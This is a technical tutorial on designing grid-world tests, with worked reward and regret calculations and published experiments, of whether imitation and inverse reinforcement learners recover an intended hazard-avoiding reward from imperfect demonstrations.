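# Testing in grid worlds whether imitation learning recovers the intended reward from imperfect demonstrations

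## Rewards, demonstrations and the question a grid test asks

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from recordings of another agent, the demonstrator, doing it. The learner may be a robot arm, a driving program or a marker on a simulated board. The demonstrator may be a person or a program, and need not be good at the task. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) use "teacher" for any agent that provides information on how to act, expert or not.

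An agent that copies a flawed demonstrator will copy the flaws, and one that copies a good demonstrator may still miss what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why" the expert acts that way. It is hard to check whether an agent has learned the "why" from a human driver, because nobody has written down the driver's goal. In a grid world, a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time, the experimenter writes the goal first, then generates the demonstrations, and can then compare what the agent learned with that goal.

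### The short-detour grid

Two rows and five columns are enough to show the difficulty. Call this layout the short-detour grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | free | free | free | free | free |
| Bottom row | start | hazard | hazard | hazard | goal |

A state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which here is just the cell it occupies. An action is a move up, down, left or right. A move against the outer edge leaves the agent in place but still counts as a move. The reward function assigns a number to every step. Each move subtracts 1, entering a hazard tile subtracts a further h, and reaching the goal adds 10 and ends the episode. In the basic version, entering a hazard tile does not end the episode. This function is the intended reward because the experimenter wrote it and the demonstrator is meant to pursue it.

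A Markov decision process, the usual formal model for problems of this kind, consists of states, actions, a reward function and rules for where each action leads. The definition in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also includes a time limit and a discount factor, which gives less weight to later rewards. The short-detour grid has no discounting, so the return is the sum of the rewards collected in one episode.

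A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. One policy goes straight along the bottom row, crossing three hazards and reaching the goal in four moves, for a return of 10 − 4 − 3h = 6 − 3h. Another goes up, four cells right and down, reaching the goal in six moves without touching a hazard, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. No other route does better than both, because any route that leaves the bottom row needs one move up and another down. It therefore takes at least six moves, and if it also touches a hazard it returns at most 4 − h.

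The safe route returns 4 and the short route returns 6 − 3h, so the safe route is better when h is above 2/3. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as the highest return any policy can reach minus the return of the policy in question. With h = 1, the short route returns 3, so its regret is 1. Regret under the intended reward is the standard measure of a learner's performance on a grid.

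### Three families of learner

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The learner fits a policy to recorded state-action pairs, making the recorded actions as likely as possible by minimising the sum of −log π(a|s) over all pairs, where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s. On a small grid the solution is a table of action frequencies for each state. Suppose h = 1 and the demonstrator takes the safe route in seven episodes out of ten and the short route in the other three. The clone then goes up from the start with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, reproducing the demonstrator's lapses, and its average return is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7, exactly the demonstrator's. The 2025 textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* warns that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can reproduce behaviour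 that departs from the policy the expert intended. Cloning also teaches only what the expert did at states the expert visited, which Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, regard as its fundamental weakness. If all ten demonstrations follow the safe route, the frequency table has no entries for the three hazard cells, so an agent that slips into one has no data on what to do there.

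Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then plans with that reward to obtain a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, work with three common assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves: acting optimally, maximising return plus a bonus for randomness, or choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value. A learned reward can be useful in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of crossing a city quickly. A policy trained to copy the expert's actions learns to turn right at a particular intersection and can fail at intersections the expert never reached. An IRL learner might instead learn a preference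 for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and find such roads elsewhere. Whether it does is uncertain, because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

Adversarial imitation learning trains two components against each other. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the agent learns by trial and error to produce behaviour that the discriminator cannot tell from the demonstrator's. The agent's reward is the discriminator's output, so it measures resemblance to the demonstrator. The best-known version is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), from 2016. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis present it as a response to cloning's trouble in unfamiliar states, because the agent practises in the environment and so gets feedback in states that its own mistakes lead to. If training succeeds, the agent's occupancy, meaning how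 often it visits each state or each state and action, matches the demonstrator's. For the safe route, that means one visit to the start, one to each top-row cell, and none to the hazards.

### What a matched route leaves open

Suppose h = 1 and the learner follows the safe route, as every demonstration does. It may have learned the intended reward, which gives a penalty of 1 for entering a hazard tile. It may instead have learned a reward that penalizes entering any of the three middle cells of the bottom row by 1, whether or not they contain hazards. These two functions give the same reward at every step on the short-detour grid, so no number of demonstrations from that grid could distinguish them.

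Suppose the three hazards are now in the middle of the top row and the bottom row is clear. Under the intended reward, the straight route returns 6 and the route over the top returns 4 − 3 = 1. A learner that penalizes position still values the straight route at 3 and the top route at 4, so it takes the top route through all three hazards, for a regret of 5. A clone that stores its actions cell by cell takes the same route.

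*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) describes Labyrinth, a maze environment for testing imitation learners. Its hazard version generates mazes with at least two routes to the goal and puts ice on tiles that belong to only one of them. Stepping on the ice breaks it and ends the episode in failure. For evaluation, researchers can keep the walls, start and goal in place and move the ice to the route that used to be safe.

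When a learner reproduces the demonstrated route, a grid test checks whether the learner's reward also picks out the best route in layouts that no demonstrator crossed. The best route is the one that scores highest under the intended reward.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports grid-world experiments in which a neural network failed to recover the intended reward even though it was trained on the true reward values, attached to images of an expert's moves. This is a much easier task than inferring a reward from behaviour. The network's output closely matched the true reward on transitions like those in training. But when the experimenters added a second goal block, the output was near 0 when the agent reached one of the goals, although the true reward was 1. The network had learned to output a negative number whenever a goal block was in view, which works as long as there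 is only one goal and it disappears from view when the agent reaches it. Learning from images was partly responsible, and a learner with a table of ten cells would not make this particular mistake. But the reward labels were correct, so neither a faulty demonstrator nor a faulty inference from behaviour can explain the error.

Lazzati and Metelli study the same gap theoretically. They assume the demonstrator acts optimally and average the rewards that fit the behaviour, within a bounded set constructed to favour no policy over another. Up to rescaling, the average reward is 1 for the demonstrated action in each state the demonstrator visited and 0 for any other action there. In the short-detour grid, that would reward going up at the start, right along the top and down at the end, with no term for hazards. In simulations on ten-by-ten grids, agents planning with such averages tended to repeat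 the demonstrator's actions in a second grid that reversed the direction of every arrow action.

So a method that tries to infer why the demonstrator acted, from the demonstrations alone, can end up capturing only how it acted. Practical IRL learners usually avoid this by restricting the form of the reward, for instance to depend only on the type of tile, which rules out the position-based reward above. A fair test has to count that restriction as information supplied by the experimenter.

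### Copying, doing the task and holding the reward

Three outcomes are easy to confuse. A learner copies the behaviour if its actions or its occupancy match the demonstrator's. It does the task if its regret is low in the grid at hand. It recovers the intended reward if its learned reward favours the same policies as the intended reward in other layouts too. The two rewards need not be equal, since, as Gleave and Toyer note, some differences between rewards, such as overall scale, never change which policy is best.

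The clone of the seven-in-ten demonstrator copies it perfectly and has an average regret of 0.3. A learner that saw the same ten episodes and always took the safe route would copy less accurately but do the task better, with a return of 4. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives more extreme cases, in which maximising the reward is straightforward but cloning the demonstrator is impossible. It therefore measures success by how well the learner matches the demonstrator's reward, regardless of whether their actions agree.

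A learner that does the task without recovering the reward is harder to detect, because it still scores well. Three counts describe each route: moves, hazard entries and arrivals at the goal. The safe route has counts 6, 0 and 1, so its return is −6 − 0h + 10 = 4 for any hazard penalty h. A learner that matches those counts gets the demonstrator's return even if it hasn't learned the hazard penalty. Gammelli and colleagues set out the general result. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, and the learner's expected feature totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then their returns differ by at most ε, even when the recovered reward differs from the true one. This guarantee is useful to someone who only wants the task done in that environment. But a high return on the training grid doesn't show that the learner has recovered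 the true reward, since a learner with the wrong reward could achieve the same return.

Zhou and Li make a related distinction between "data alignment", where a reward fits the demonstrations, and "task alignment", where every acceptable policy scores higher under the reward than every unacceptable one. Task alignment is the better target, but checking it on a single grid is still a lenient test. With h = 1, and only the safe route counting as acceptable, a learned reward with a penalty of 5 for each hazard is task-aligned on the short-detour grid. It also passes the test with the hazards moved to the top row. It fails if avoiding the hazards takes four extra moves instead of two, because crossing three hazards at a penalty of 1 each is then better than the detour, which this learner still takes. Passing on one changed layout therefore rules out only the wrong rewards that lead to a wrong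 route on that layout.

### Why use a toy

The usual benchmarks are poorly suited to this question. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* points out that researchers commonly test imitation learners on tasks borrowed from reinforcement learning, where the demonstrator's intent is often trivial (in most of one popular set of simulated-body tasks, it is to run forward) and the test setting is much the same as the demonstration setting. Gavenski and Rodrigues add that finding the optimal behaviour for any given state is virtually impossible in continuous-control tasks. On the short-detour grid, a reader can find it by hand. For larger grids, a program can use value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the states it leads to until the values settle.

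Small tasks are also quick to repeat and easy to narrow to a single problem. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) compare the tasks in *DERAIL*, a diagnostic suite for learners of this kind, to the unit tests programmers write for single pieces of code, which are less realistic than a trial of the whole system but are fast, reliable and able to isolate a failure. They ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds. One of their tasks is a tree with two left-or-right choices, in which the expert starts at the root and always heads for the best leaf, while the learner starts on the other branch. The demonstrations contain no information about which of the two leaves on that branch is better, so the cause is clear when a learner that relies on them goes wrong there.

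The experimenter also controls the demonstrator's faults. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In one version, the first demonstrator knows about one portal, the second knows about two, and so on, and each acts as if the portals it does not know about did not exist. The experimenters therefore know which shortcuts each demonstrator missed and that it missed them out of ignorance, information that recordings of human drivers do not include.

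A test of this kind runs in the following order, and an error at any step spoils the ones after it:

1. Lay out a grid on which different rewards lead to different routes, and reserve some layouts, the held-out grids, for testing alone.
2. Produce demonstrations whose faults are of a known kind and frequency.
3. Choose a learner, and work out what its training method can extract from those demonstrations and what it assumes about the demonstrator's mistakes.
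4. Rule out coding errors and effects of episode length, either of which can look like a misunderstood goal or like success.
5. Measure regret on the held-out grids and compare the learned reward with the intended one.
6. Judge how much of the result would carry over to a larger system.

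## Laying out a grid in which different goals produce different behaviour

A grid test can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different behaviour somewhere in it. Many rewards have the same best routes on a given grid, and some pairs have the same best routes on every possible grid. The experimenter has to know which differences between rewards can affect behaviour, and then design a layout in which they do.

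### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The simplest alternative to any intended reward is zero at every step. On the short-detour grid, it gives the safe route, the short route and walking in circles the same return, 0, so all three are optimal and any demonstration fits. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the general problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward, but as Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the paper, some rewards arbitrarily close to zero still meet this requirement. For example, dividing the intended reward by a thousand gives the safe route a return of 0.004 and the short route 0.003 when h = 1, so the safe route is still the best.

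Ng and Russell suggest heuristics for choosing among the candidate rewards, such as preferring one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This gives a single reward, but the preference comes from the researcher and adds no information about the demonstrator.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless, since it stretches every return equally. A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with Φ = 0 at the end of the episode, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ by action a with

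R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The function Φ is the potential. Along any route the potential of each intermediate state comes in once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, and the two cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every route from that state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their order stays as it was.

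Two states are enough to check this. From state A, the agent can leave for a reward of 3, or move to state B for a reward of −1 and leave from there for 6. Without discounting, going through B is better because it gives a total of 5 rather than 3. Now let Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 7. Leaving from A gives 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. Moving to B gives −1 + 7 − 2 = 4 and leaving from B gives 6 + 0 − 7 = −1, for a total of 3. Both totals have fallen by Φ(A) = 2, so going through B is still better by 2, even though the reward for leaving from B has changed from 6 to −1.

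The subtraction on departure keeps this shaping safe. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero round any cycle. Suppose the agent can also walk back from B to A for a reward of −1. A round trip then totals −2 under the original reward and 4 − 6 = −2 under the shaped one. If a designer added 5 for entering B without subtracting it on departure, the round trip would total −1 + 5 − 1 = 3, and the agent would do best to walk back and forth for ever.

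Shaping makes a learned reward hard to interpret by inspection. On the short-detour grid with h = 1, if each of the three hazard cells has a potential of 1 and every other cell has a potential of 0, stepping from the start onto the first hazard gives a reward of −1, the same as an ordinary move. A researcher who inspected only that step would conclude that the learner had missed the penalty. The next two steps give −2 each, and the last step, onto the goal, gives 8 instead of 9. The short route's return is still −1 − 2 − 2 + 8 = 3.

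Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any change other than shaping and positive scaling may alter the best policy, unless one assumes something about the environment. Working on one fixed grid is a strong assumption of this kind, so many more rewards give the same best policy there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which. To construct a rival reward from this result, one can assign any value Ψ(s) to each state s, then set the rewards so that the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. The shortfall can be any size, and it would represent the severity of a mistake.

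Recorded routes constrain the reward even less, because an optimal demonstrator does not visit every state. Skalse and colleagues find that the reward in unvisited states is effectively unconstrained, except that it must not make leaving the demonstrated path attractive. Suppose a reward for the short-detour grid subtracts 20 for stepping from a free cell onto a hazard but nothing extra for moving from one hazard to the next. That reward fits demonstrations of the safe route as well as the intended reward does.

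More data of the same kind does not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists who infer preferences from people's choices have the same difficulty, and Rawat and Rust (2026) still list it among the basic challenges the two fields share in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

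Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues consider data sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would have produced the same data also give the same result for that purpose. Optimal demonstrations are sufficient for acting well in the grid they came from, but not always for acting well in another grid.

### What a safe route shows about severity

The size of the hazard penalty, h, matters elsewhere but has little effect on the demonstrations. On the short-detour grid, a demonstrator who always takes the safe route shows only that h is above 2/3, the value at which the two routes tie, so h could be 0.7 or 7,000.

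A longer detour gives a stronger bound. The long-detour grid adds a row and puts a wall across the middle:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | free | free | free | free | free |
| Middle row | free | wall | wall | wall | free |
| Bottom row | start | hazard | hazard | hazard | goal |

The safe route now goes up twice, right four times and down twice, which takes 8 moves and returns 10 − 8 = 2. The short route still returns 6 − 3h, so the safe route is better only when h is above 4/3.

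If avoiding the three hazards takes d extra moves, the safe route returns 6 − d, and a demonstrator who takes it shows that 3h > d. With k hazards on the direct route, the condition is kh > d. A demonstrator who takes a two-move detour around a single hazard would therefore show that h is above 2, three times the bound from the short-detour grid. For a detour of a given length, a narrow strip of hazards gives a higher lower bound on h than a wide one.

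Crossing the hazards also gives information. With a penalty of h = 1, an optimal demonstrator takes the detour on the short-detour grid and crosses the hazards on the long-detour grid, where crossing returns 3 and the detour returns 2. Taking the short detour shows that h is above 2/3, and crossing on the other grid shows that it is below 4/3. Neither grid alone could have given both bounds. Skalse and colleagues expect demonstrations from several environments to reduce ambiguity for similar reasons, and cite earlier work that observed this.

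The demonstrator never crosses a catastrophic hazard, so its routes give no upper bound on h, and the lower bound rises only in proportion to the length of the detour. With three hazards, the demonstrator would have to accept 3,000 extra moves to show that h exceeds 1,000. If it may also stay at home for a return of 0, the goal has to be worth at least 3,004 to justify the trip. With the goal worth 10, the longest detour that doesn't lose reward overall is six moves, which shows only that h is above 2. On the grid as defined, staying put loses 1 per move, so the demonstrator would eventually accept a detour of any length, but the experimenter would still need episodes thousands of moves long to measure one number. The experimenter therefore can't use optimal routes on grids of ordinary size to tell a minor hazard from a catastrophic one, although a demonstrator who makes serious mistakes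 less often than minor ones gives some further evidence of severity.

### Letting the demonstrator pay for care

*Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) avoids the problem by adding an action. Its grid is four cells by six, with a cliff along one edge and the goal at the end of the cliff. Falling off ends the episode with a very large negative reward, reaching the goal ends it with a medium positive one, and each action gives a small negative reward. The agent sometimes moves in a random direction instead of the one it chose.

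In this version, an action consists of a direction and a level of carefulness, c. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^−c, and the penalty for the move rises linearly with c. The intended move succeeds half the time at level 1 and about 97% of the time at level 5. A demonstrator near the cliff has a reason to be careful, and how careful it is depends on how bad the fall would be.

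The level of care a demonstrator chooses for a single move beside the cliff is much more informative than a detour. Suppose each level of care subtracts κ from the reward, and let q be the probability that a slip takes the agent over the edge and L the loss from falling. At level c the expected loss is 2^−c × qL. Going from level c − 1 to level c reduces the expected loss by 2^−c × qL, so a demonstrator who chooses level c shows that qL lies between 2^c × κ and 2^(c+1) × κ. Choosing level 5 puts qL between 32κ and 64κ, and choosing level 10 puts it between 1,024κ and 2,048κ. Each additional level subtracts the same amount from the reward but doubles both bounds. At the highest available level, the choice gives only a lower bound.

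Hanslope and Aitchison compared three cases. The baseline was an existing IRL method, without carefulness, that recovers the reward exactly given unlimited data. From 10,000 recorded episodes, or rollouts, it located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. They attribute this to a shortage of data, which is plausible because a competent demonstrator rarely steps off the cliff and so leaves little evidence of how large the penalty is.

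The second case used 14 levels of carefulness, and a program computed the optimal policy. An IRL method based on Ng and Russell's approach recovered the severity of the penalty from 100 rollouts of that policy. The human player in the third case was one of the two researchers, who held down a key for longer to move more carefully. Ten of these rollouts were enough to capture the severity, though the inferred rewards varied considerably from cell to cell.

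The result is stronger evidence for the idea than for the specific ratio of 100 rollouts to 10,000. The baseline differs from the other two cases in its learning method as well as in lacking the carefulness signal, so the signal may not explain all of the improvement. In the simulated case, the method maximises the gap between the chosen action and the next best, with rewards capped at 1,000 and no penalty for large ones, so the absolute size of its answer presumably depends partly on the cap. The human player also knew the rules and entered the level of care explicitly. Hanslope and Aitchison leave the harder task of inferring care from ordinary behaviour, such as how slowly someone moves, to future work.

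### LavaCrossing and the choices behind a layout

Most experimenters adapt existing grids. A common starting point is LavaCrossing, an environment in MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. According to the Farama Foundation's *Crossing* page, the agent must reach a green square in the opposite corner of a room while avoiding rivers of lava. Each river runs straight across the room and has a single safe crossing point, and a path to the goal always exists. The ready-made versions are a 9-by-9 map with one, two or three crossings and an 11-by-11 map with five. A companion environment, SimpleCrossing, replaces the lava with walls.

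Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ maximum steps), which is always at least 0.1. Touching lava or running out of time ends the episode with a reward of 0. Lava has no penalty of its own, and the agent avoids it because touching it means losing the reward for reaching the goal.

That makes LavaCrossing poorly suited to measuring hazard severity. If hazards in the short-detour grid also ended the episode, stepping onto the first one would return −1 − h, while the safe route would return 4. The safe route would be better for any h above −5, so demonstrations of it would fit even a hazard that gave the agent a bonus of 4. They would fit a reward with no hazard term equally well, and in LavaCrossing that reward would be correct.

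Ending the episode when the agent enters a hazard still has advantages. It is realistic, since a robot that drives off a ledge doesn't carry on to its destination, and it makes success or failure easy to score. Hazards that only reduce reward are suited to testing whether the learner has the right trade-off between danger and delay. MiniGrid supports this through an add-on called NoDeath. According to the Farama Foundation, it prevents death in chosen cells and gives the agent a negative reward there instead, −1 by default.

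The default lava penalty is too large to create a trade-off. An agent that touches lava once and then reaches the goal ends with a total reward below 0, while one that arrives safely earns at least 0.1, so no shortcut through lava is worthwhile. With a limit of 300 steps, each step reduces the reward by 0.9 ÷ 300 = 0.003, and a ten-step detour reduces it by 0.03. An optimal demonstrator would cross a single lava tile to avoid that detour only if the penalty were below 0.03. An experimenter who wants crossings in some layouts and detours in others has to set the penalty using this calculation.

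The next decision is whether the learner's input labels hazards explicitly. LavaCrossing describes every tile by its object type, colour and state, so lava has its own code. A learner given that code can represent "entering lava is bad" as a single weight. If the input is raw pixels or sensor readings, the learner must also learn to recognise lava, and a failure could come from either perception or a mistaken goal. Labelled hazards remove this ambiguity, so they make the better first test. Latent hazards, which the learner must recognise for itself, are closer to most real problems and are better tested once the learner has passed with labelled ones.

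If an object is always in the same position, an agent can learn to seek the position instead of the object. LavaCrossing always puts the goal in the corner opposite the agent's start, so a reward for reaching that corner fits every successful demonstration. Its rivers vary between episodes by default, but the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes an add-on that keeps the same configuration at every reset. A fixed layout is convenient for debugging and for computing exact answers, but during the test itself, anything whose position should not matter should move between episodes.

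DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* (2017) tested two reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow DQN, in a grid where the lava moved between training and testing. In training, the shortest path ran beside the lava. At test time, the lava shifted by a row and blocked that path, leaving a slightly longer way round. Both agents did poorly. MiniGrid has a version of the task, *Dist Shift*, with one layout for training and one for testing.

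Those agents learned by trial and error from the reward itself, without demonstrations. An imitation learner that fails the same test may have failed for the same reason, too little variety in training. Training one agent directly on the intended reward, in the same layouts, would test this. If that agent also walks into the relocated lava, the problem is the layouts rather than imitation.

The learner's field of view matters most when the demonstrator can see more than the learner. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a corridor that has a goal at either the left or the right end. The demonstrator knows which end and walks straight there, but the learner sees only a few cells around itself. A learner trained to imitate goes left or right with equal probability at every step until it sees an end, although it would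 do far better to pick a direction and stick to it. The paper proves that a cloned policy averages the demonstrator's actions over all the states that look alike to the learner.

On the short-detour grid, suppose the hazards (h = 1) are in the bottom row in half the episodes and in the middle of the top row in the other half. The demonstrator sees where they are and averages (4 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5. To a learner that can't see them, the demonstrator seems to choose at random between going up and going right, half the time each. Always going straight would return 3 or 6, for an average of 4.5, and always going over the top would return 4 or 1, for an average of 2.5. The learner copies the demonstrator's mix of the two and averages 3.5, one point worse than an equally blind agent that always goes straight. This loss comes from copying choices that depend on information the learner lacks, not from a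 mistake about the goal.

Weihs and colleagues measured the effect in a two-dimensional version of the corridor, training 25 clones for each pairing of demonstrator and learner. Clones did nearly as well as their view allowed when the demonstrator had the same view, but much worse when the demonstrator could see even slightly farther. MiniGrid agents see a 7-by-7 window by default, while many scripted demonstrators compute shortest paths from the complete map. A test of whether the learner inferred the right goal should give the demonstrator and learner the same view, whether that is the complete map or a window.

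The movement rules and the discount factor need less thought, as long as the experimenter fixes them and gives them to the learner. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reports that none of the three standard models of demonstrator behaviour is robust to an error in either. Changing the movement rules between demonstration and test causes a separate problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if a reward may depend on the cell a move leads to, a reward that fits the demonstrations can take any value for actions whose outcomes have changed. Removing a wall from the long-detour grid changes the outcomes of some actions in this way. A learner whose reward depends only on the type of tile can't assign these values arbitrarily. For other learners, it is safer to move hazards than walls.

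### Hazards that appear only at test

The remaining choice is whether to include hazards in the demonstration grids. Leaving them out tests how the learner treats something new rather than whether it recovers the reward. If the bottom row of the short-detour grid is clear during the demonstrations, the demonstrator goes straight to the goal and earns a return of 6 whatever h is. The demonstrations then contain no information about hazards, so no method could recover the penalty from them.

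The best-known experiments of this type are in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). The learner infers the intended reward from a proxy reward, a possibly incomplete reward function written by a designer, rather than from demonstrations.

The Lavaland grid world has four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. Under the intended reward, the robot should reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The designer considers only grass, dirt and targets, and writes a proxy reward that works well in a training grid of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test grids are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. A robot that takes the proxy literally may drive through the lava, because the designer never thought to penalise it.

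Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the proxy as evidence about the intended reward, assuming that a designer is more likely to write a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training grid. The probability of writing proxy weights w̃ when the true weights are w is proportional to exp(β × w·φ̃), where φ̃ lists how much of each terrain a robot following the proxy would be expected to cross in training, and β measures how reliable the designer is. The training grid contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every proxy, and the true weight on lava doesn't affect the probability. The proxy therefore supports equally well rewards that penalise lava heavily, slightly or not at all.

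To plan cautiously, the robot then samples rewards from those that remain plausible and chooses the route with the best worst-case result across the sample. This step is essential because maximising expected reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, would amount to planning with the average reward and ignoring the uncertainty.

The short-detour grid shows how this caution can reduce the return. Suppose a learner meets three tiles of an unknown type in the bottom row, and considers it equally likely that each gives a reward of −5, 0 or 5 on first entry. The straight route then returns −9, 6 or 21, an average of 6. A learner that plans for the average therefore goes straight, while a cautious one takes the detour for a return of 4. The detour returns 13 more than the straight route if the tiles are lava, but 17 less if they are gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation,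 noting that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava. When the robot's input included a separate indicator for each terrain, the method mostly kept it out of the lava, while a robot that followed the proxy literally entered more often. They also tried a harder version in which the robot couldn't observe terrain directly. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain, and none of the numbers was reserved for lava. When the designer's proxy was a linear function of those raw numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, the method did about as well as it had with indicators.

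All the methods did much worse when the robot first classified each cell as grass, dirt or target and then applied the proxy to the label. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as target, so the robot had no sign that anything was unfamiliar when it reasoned about rewards. An early processing step can thus remove the information that caution depends on, so the choice between visible and latent hazards affects more than difficulty.

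The experiments are linked to imitation through one of the two approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use. The robot computes how it would behave in the training grid under the proxy reward, then runs ordinary IRL on that behaviour as if it were a set of demonstrations. A learner trained on real demonstrations could similarly combine uncertainty about the reward with cautious planning. But a low rate of entering lava would still show only that the learner avoids unfamiliar tiles. Testing whether it has recovered the hazard penalty requires demonstration grids with hazards that affect the demonstrator's route.

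### Solving the layouts for rival rewards

An experimenter can check candidate layouts in minutes, without training a learner, by listing the wrong rewards that a learner might plausibly acquire, solving each layout for every one of them, and comparing the best routes with those of the intended reward. Value iteration solves small grids almost instantly.

This example compares the intended reward (h = 1) with three alternatives. One ignores hazards, one penalises them too heavily (h = 5), and the third is the position-based reward, which penalises the middle of the bottom row whatever it contains. The last two appeared in earlier examples. The three available layouts are the short-detour grid, the same grid with the hazards moved to the middle of the top row, and the long-detour grid.

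| Reward | Short-detour grid | Hazards moved to top row | Long-detour grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, h = 1 | detour (4 against 3) | straight (6 against 1) | straight (3 against 2) |
| Ignores hazards, h = 0 | straight (6 against 4) | straight (6 against 4) | straight (6 against 2) |
| Overrates hazards, h = 5 | detour (4 against −9) | straight (6 against −11) | detour (2 against −9) |
| Penalises position | detour (4 against 3) | detour (4 against 3) | straight (3 against 2) |

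The brackets show the returns that each reward assigns to its own best route and to the alternative. Each rival favours a different route from the intended reward in exactly one layout. Testing on all three grids would catch all three faulty learners, while the first grid alone would catch only the one that ignores hazards.

Open grids often have several equally short routes, so two rewards can pick different routes without any loss. The next step is therefore to score each rival's route under the intended reward. Ignoring hazards gives a regret of 1 on the short-detour grid, penalising position gives the regret of 5 already found with the hazards in the top row, and overrating hazards gives a regret of 1 on the long-detour grid. A small regret may not reflect a wrong goal, because a learner with slightly noisy behaviour can lose a point for other reasons. Widening a gap is usually easy,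 but it can shrink another. For example, raising the intended penalty to 1.2 leaves the three best routes unchanged and increases the first gap from 1 to 1.6, but it reduces the gap on the long-detour grid from 1 to 0.4. The experimenter therefore has to recompute the whole table after each adjustment.

The layouts used for the demonstrations also matter. If they all come from the short-detour grid, they rule out the reward that ignores hazards but not the other two rivals. A learner that then takes the detour on the long-detour grid has guessed wrong between rewards that fit its data equally well. Adding demonstrations from the long-detour grid rules out h = 5, so the same error on another long detour would be a failure to use the evidence. The experimenter should know whether the demonstrations exclude each rival, because if they don't, the test measures the learner's default assumptions.

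The check's weak point is that it covers only the rival rewards someone thought to list. For example, a reward for reaching the bottom-right corner, whether or not the goal is there, produces the intended route in all three layouts. Exposing this confusion requires moving the goal. Moving it to the top-right cell of the short-detour grid doesn't work, because a learner heading for the corner along the top row crosses the goal on its fifth move and the test records a success (unless the learner's planner knows that the episode will end there). Moving the goal to the top-left cell of the long-detour grid separates the two rewards. Under the intended reward, the agent goes up two cells for a return of 8, whereas under the corner reward with h = 1 it goes right, across all three hazards and away from the goal.

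## Producing demonstrations with known faults

In a grid test the demonstrator is usually a program, and the experimenter chooses its faults. This helps because a learner has to interpret each step onto a hazard as either a mistake or a preference, and only someone who knows the fault can check which it was. The table shows the main faults on the short-detour grid with h = 1. For simplicity, these demonstrators choose only between the safe route and the short route.

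| Fault | Example | Short routes |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Tosses a coin between the routes in 20% of episodes, otherwise takes the better one | 10% |
| Noisy choice | Takes the better route more often, with β = 1 | 27% |
| Short-sightedness | Discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per move | 100% |
| Wrong belief | Thinks a wall blocks the top row | 100% |
| Unseen hazards | Plans as if h were 0 | 100% |
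| Mixed skill | Half the demonstrators take the better route, half toss a coin | 25% |
| Too few demonstrations | Chooses noisily with β = 1, but records only ten episodes | 27% on average, but none in 4% of such sets |
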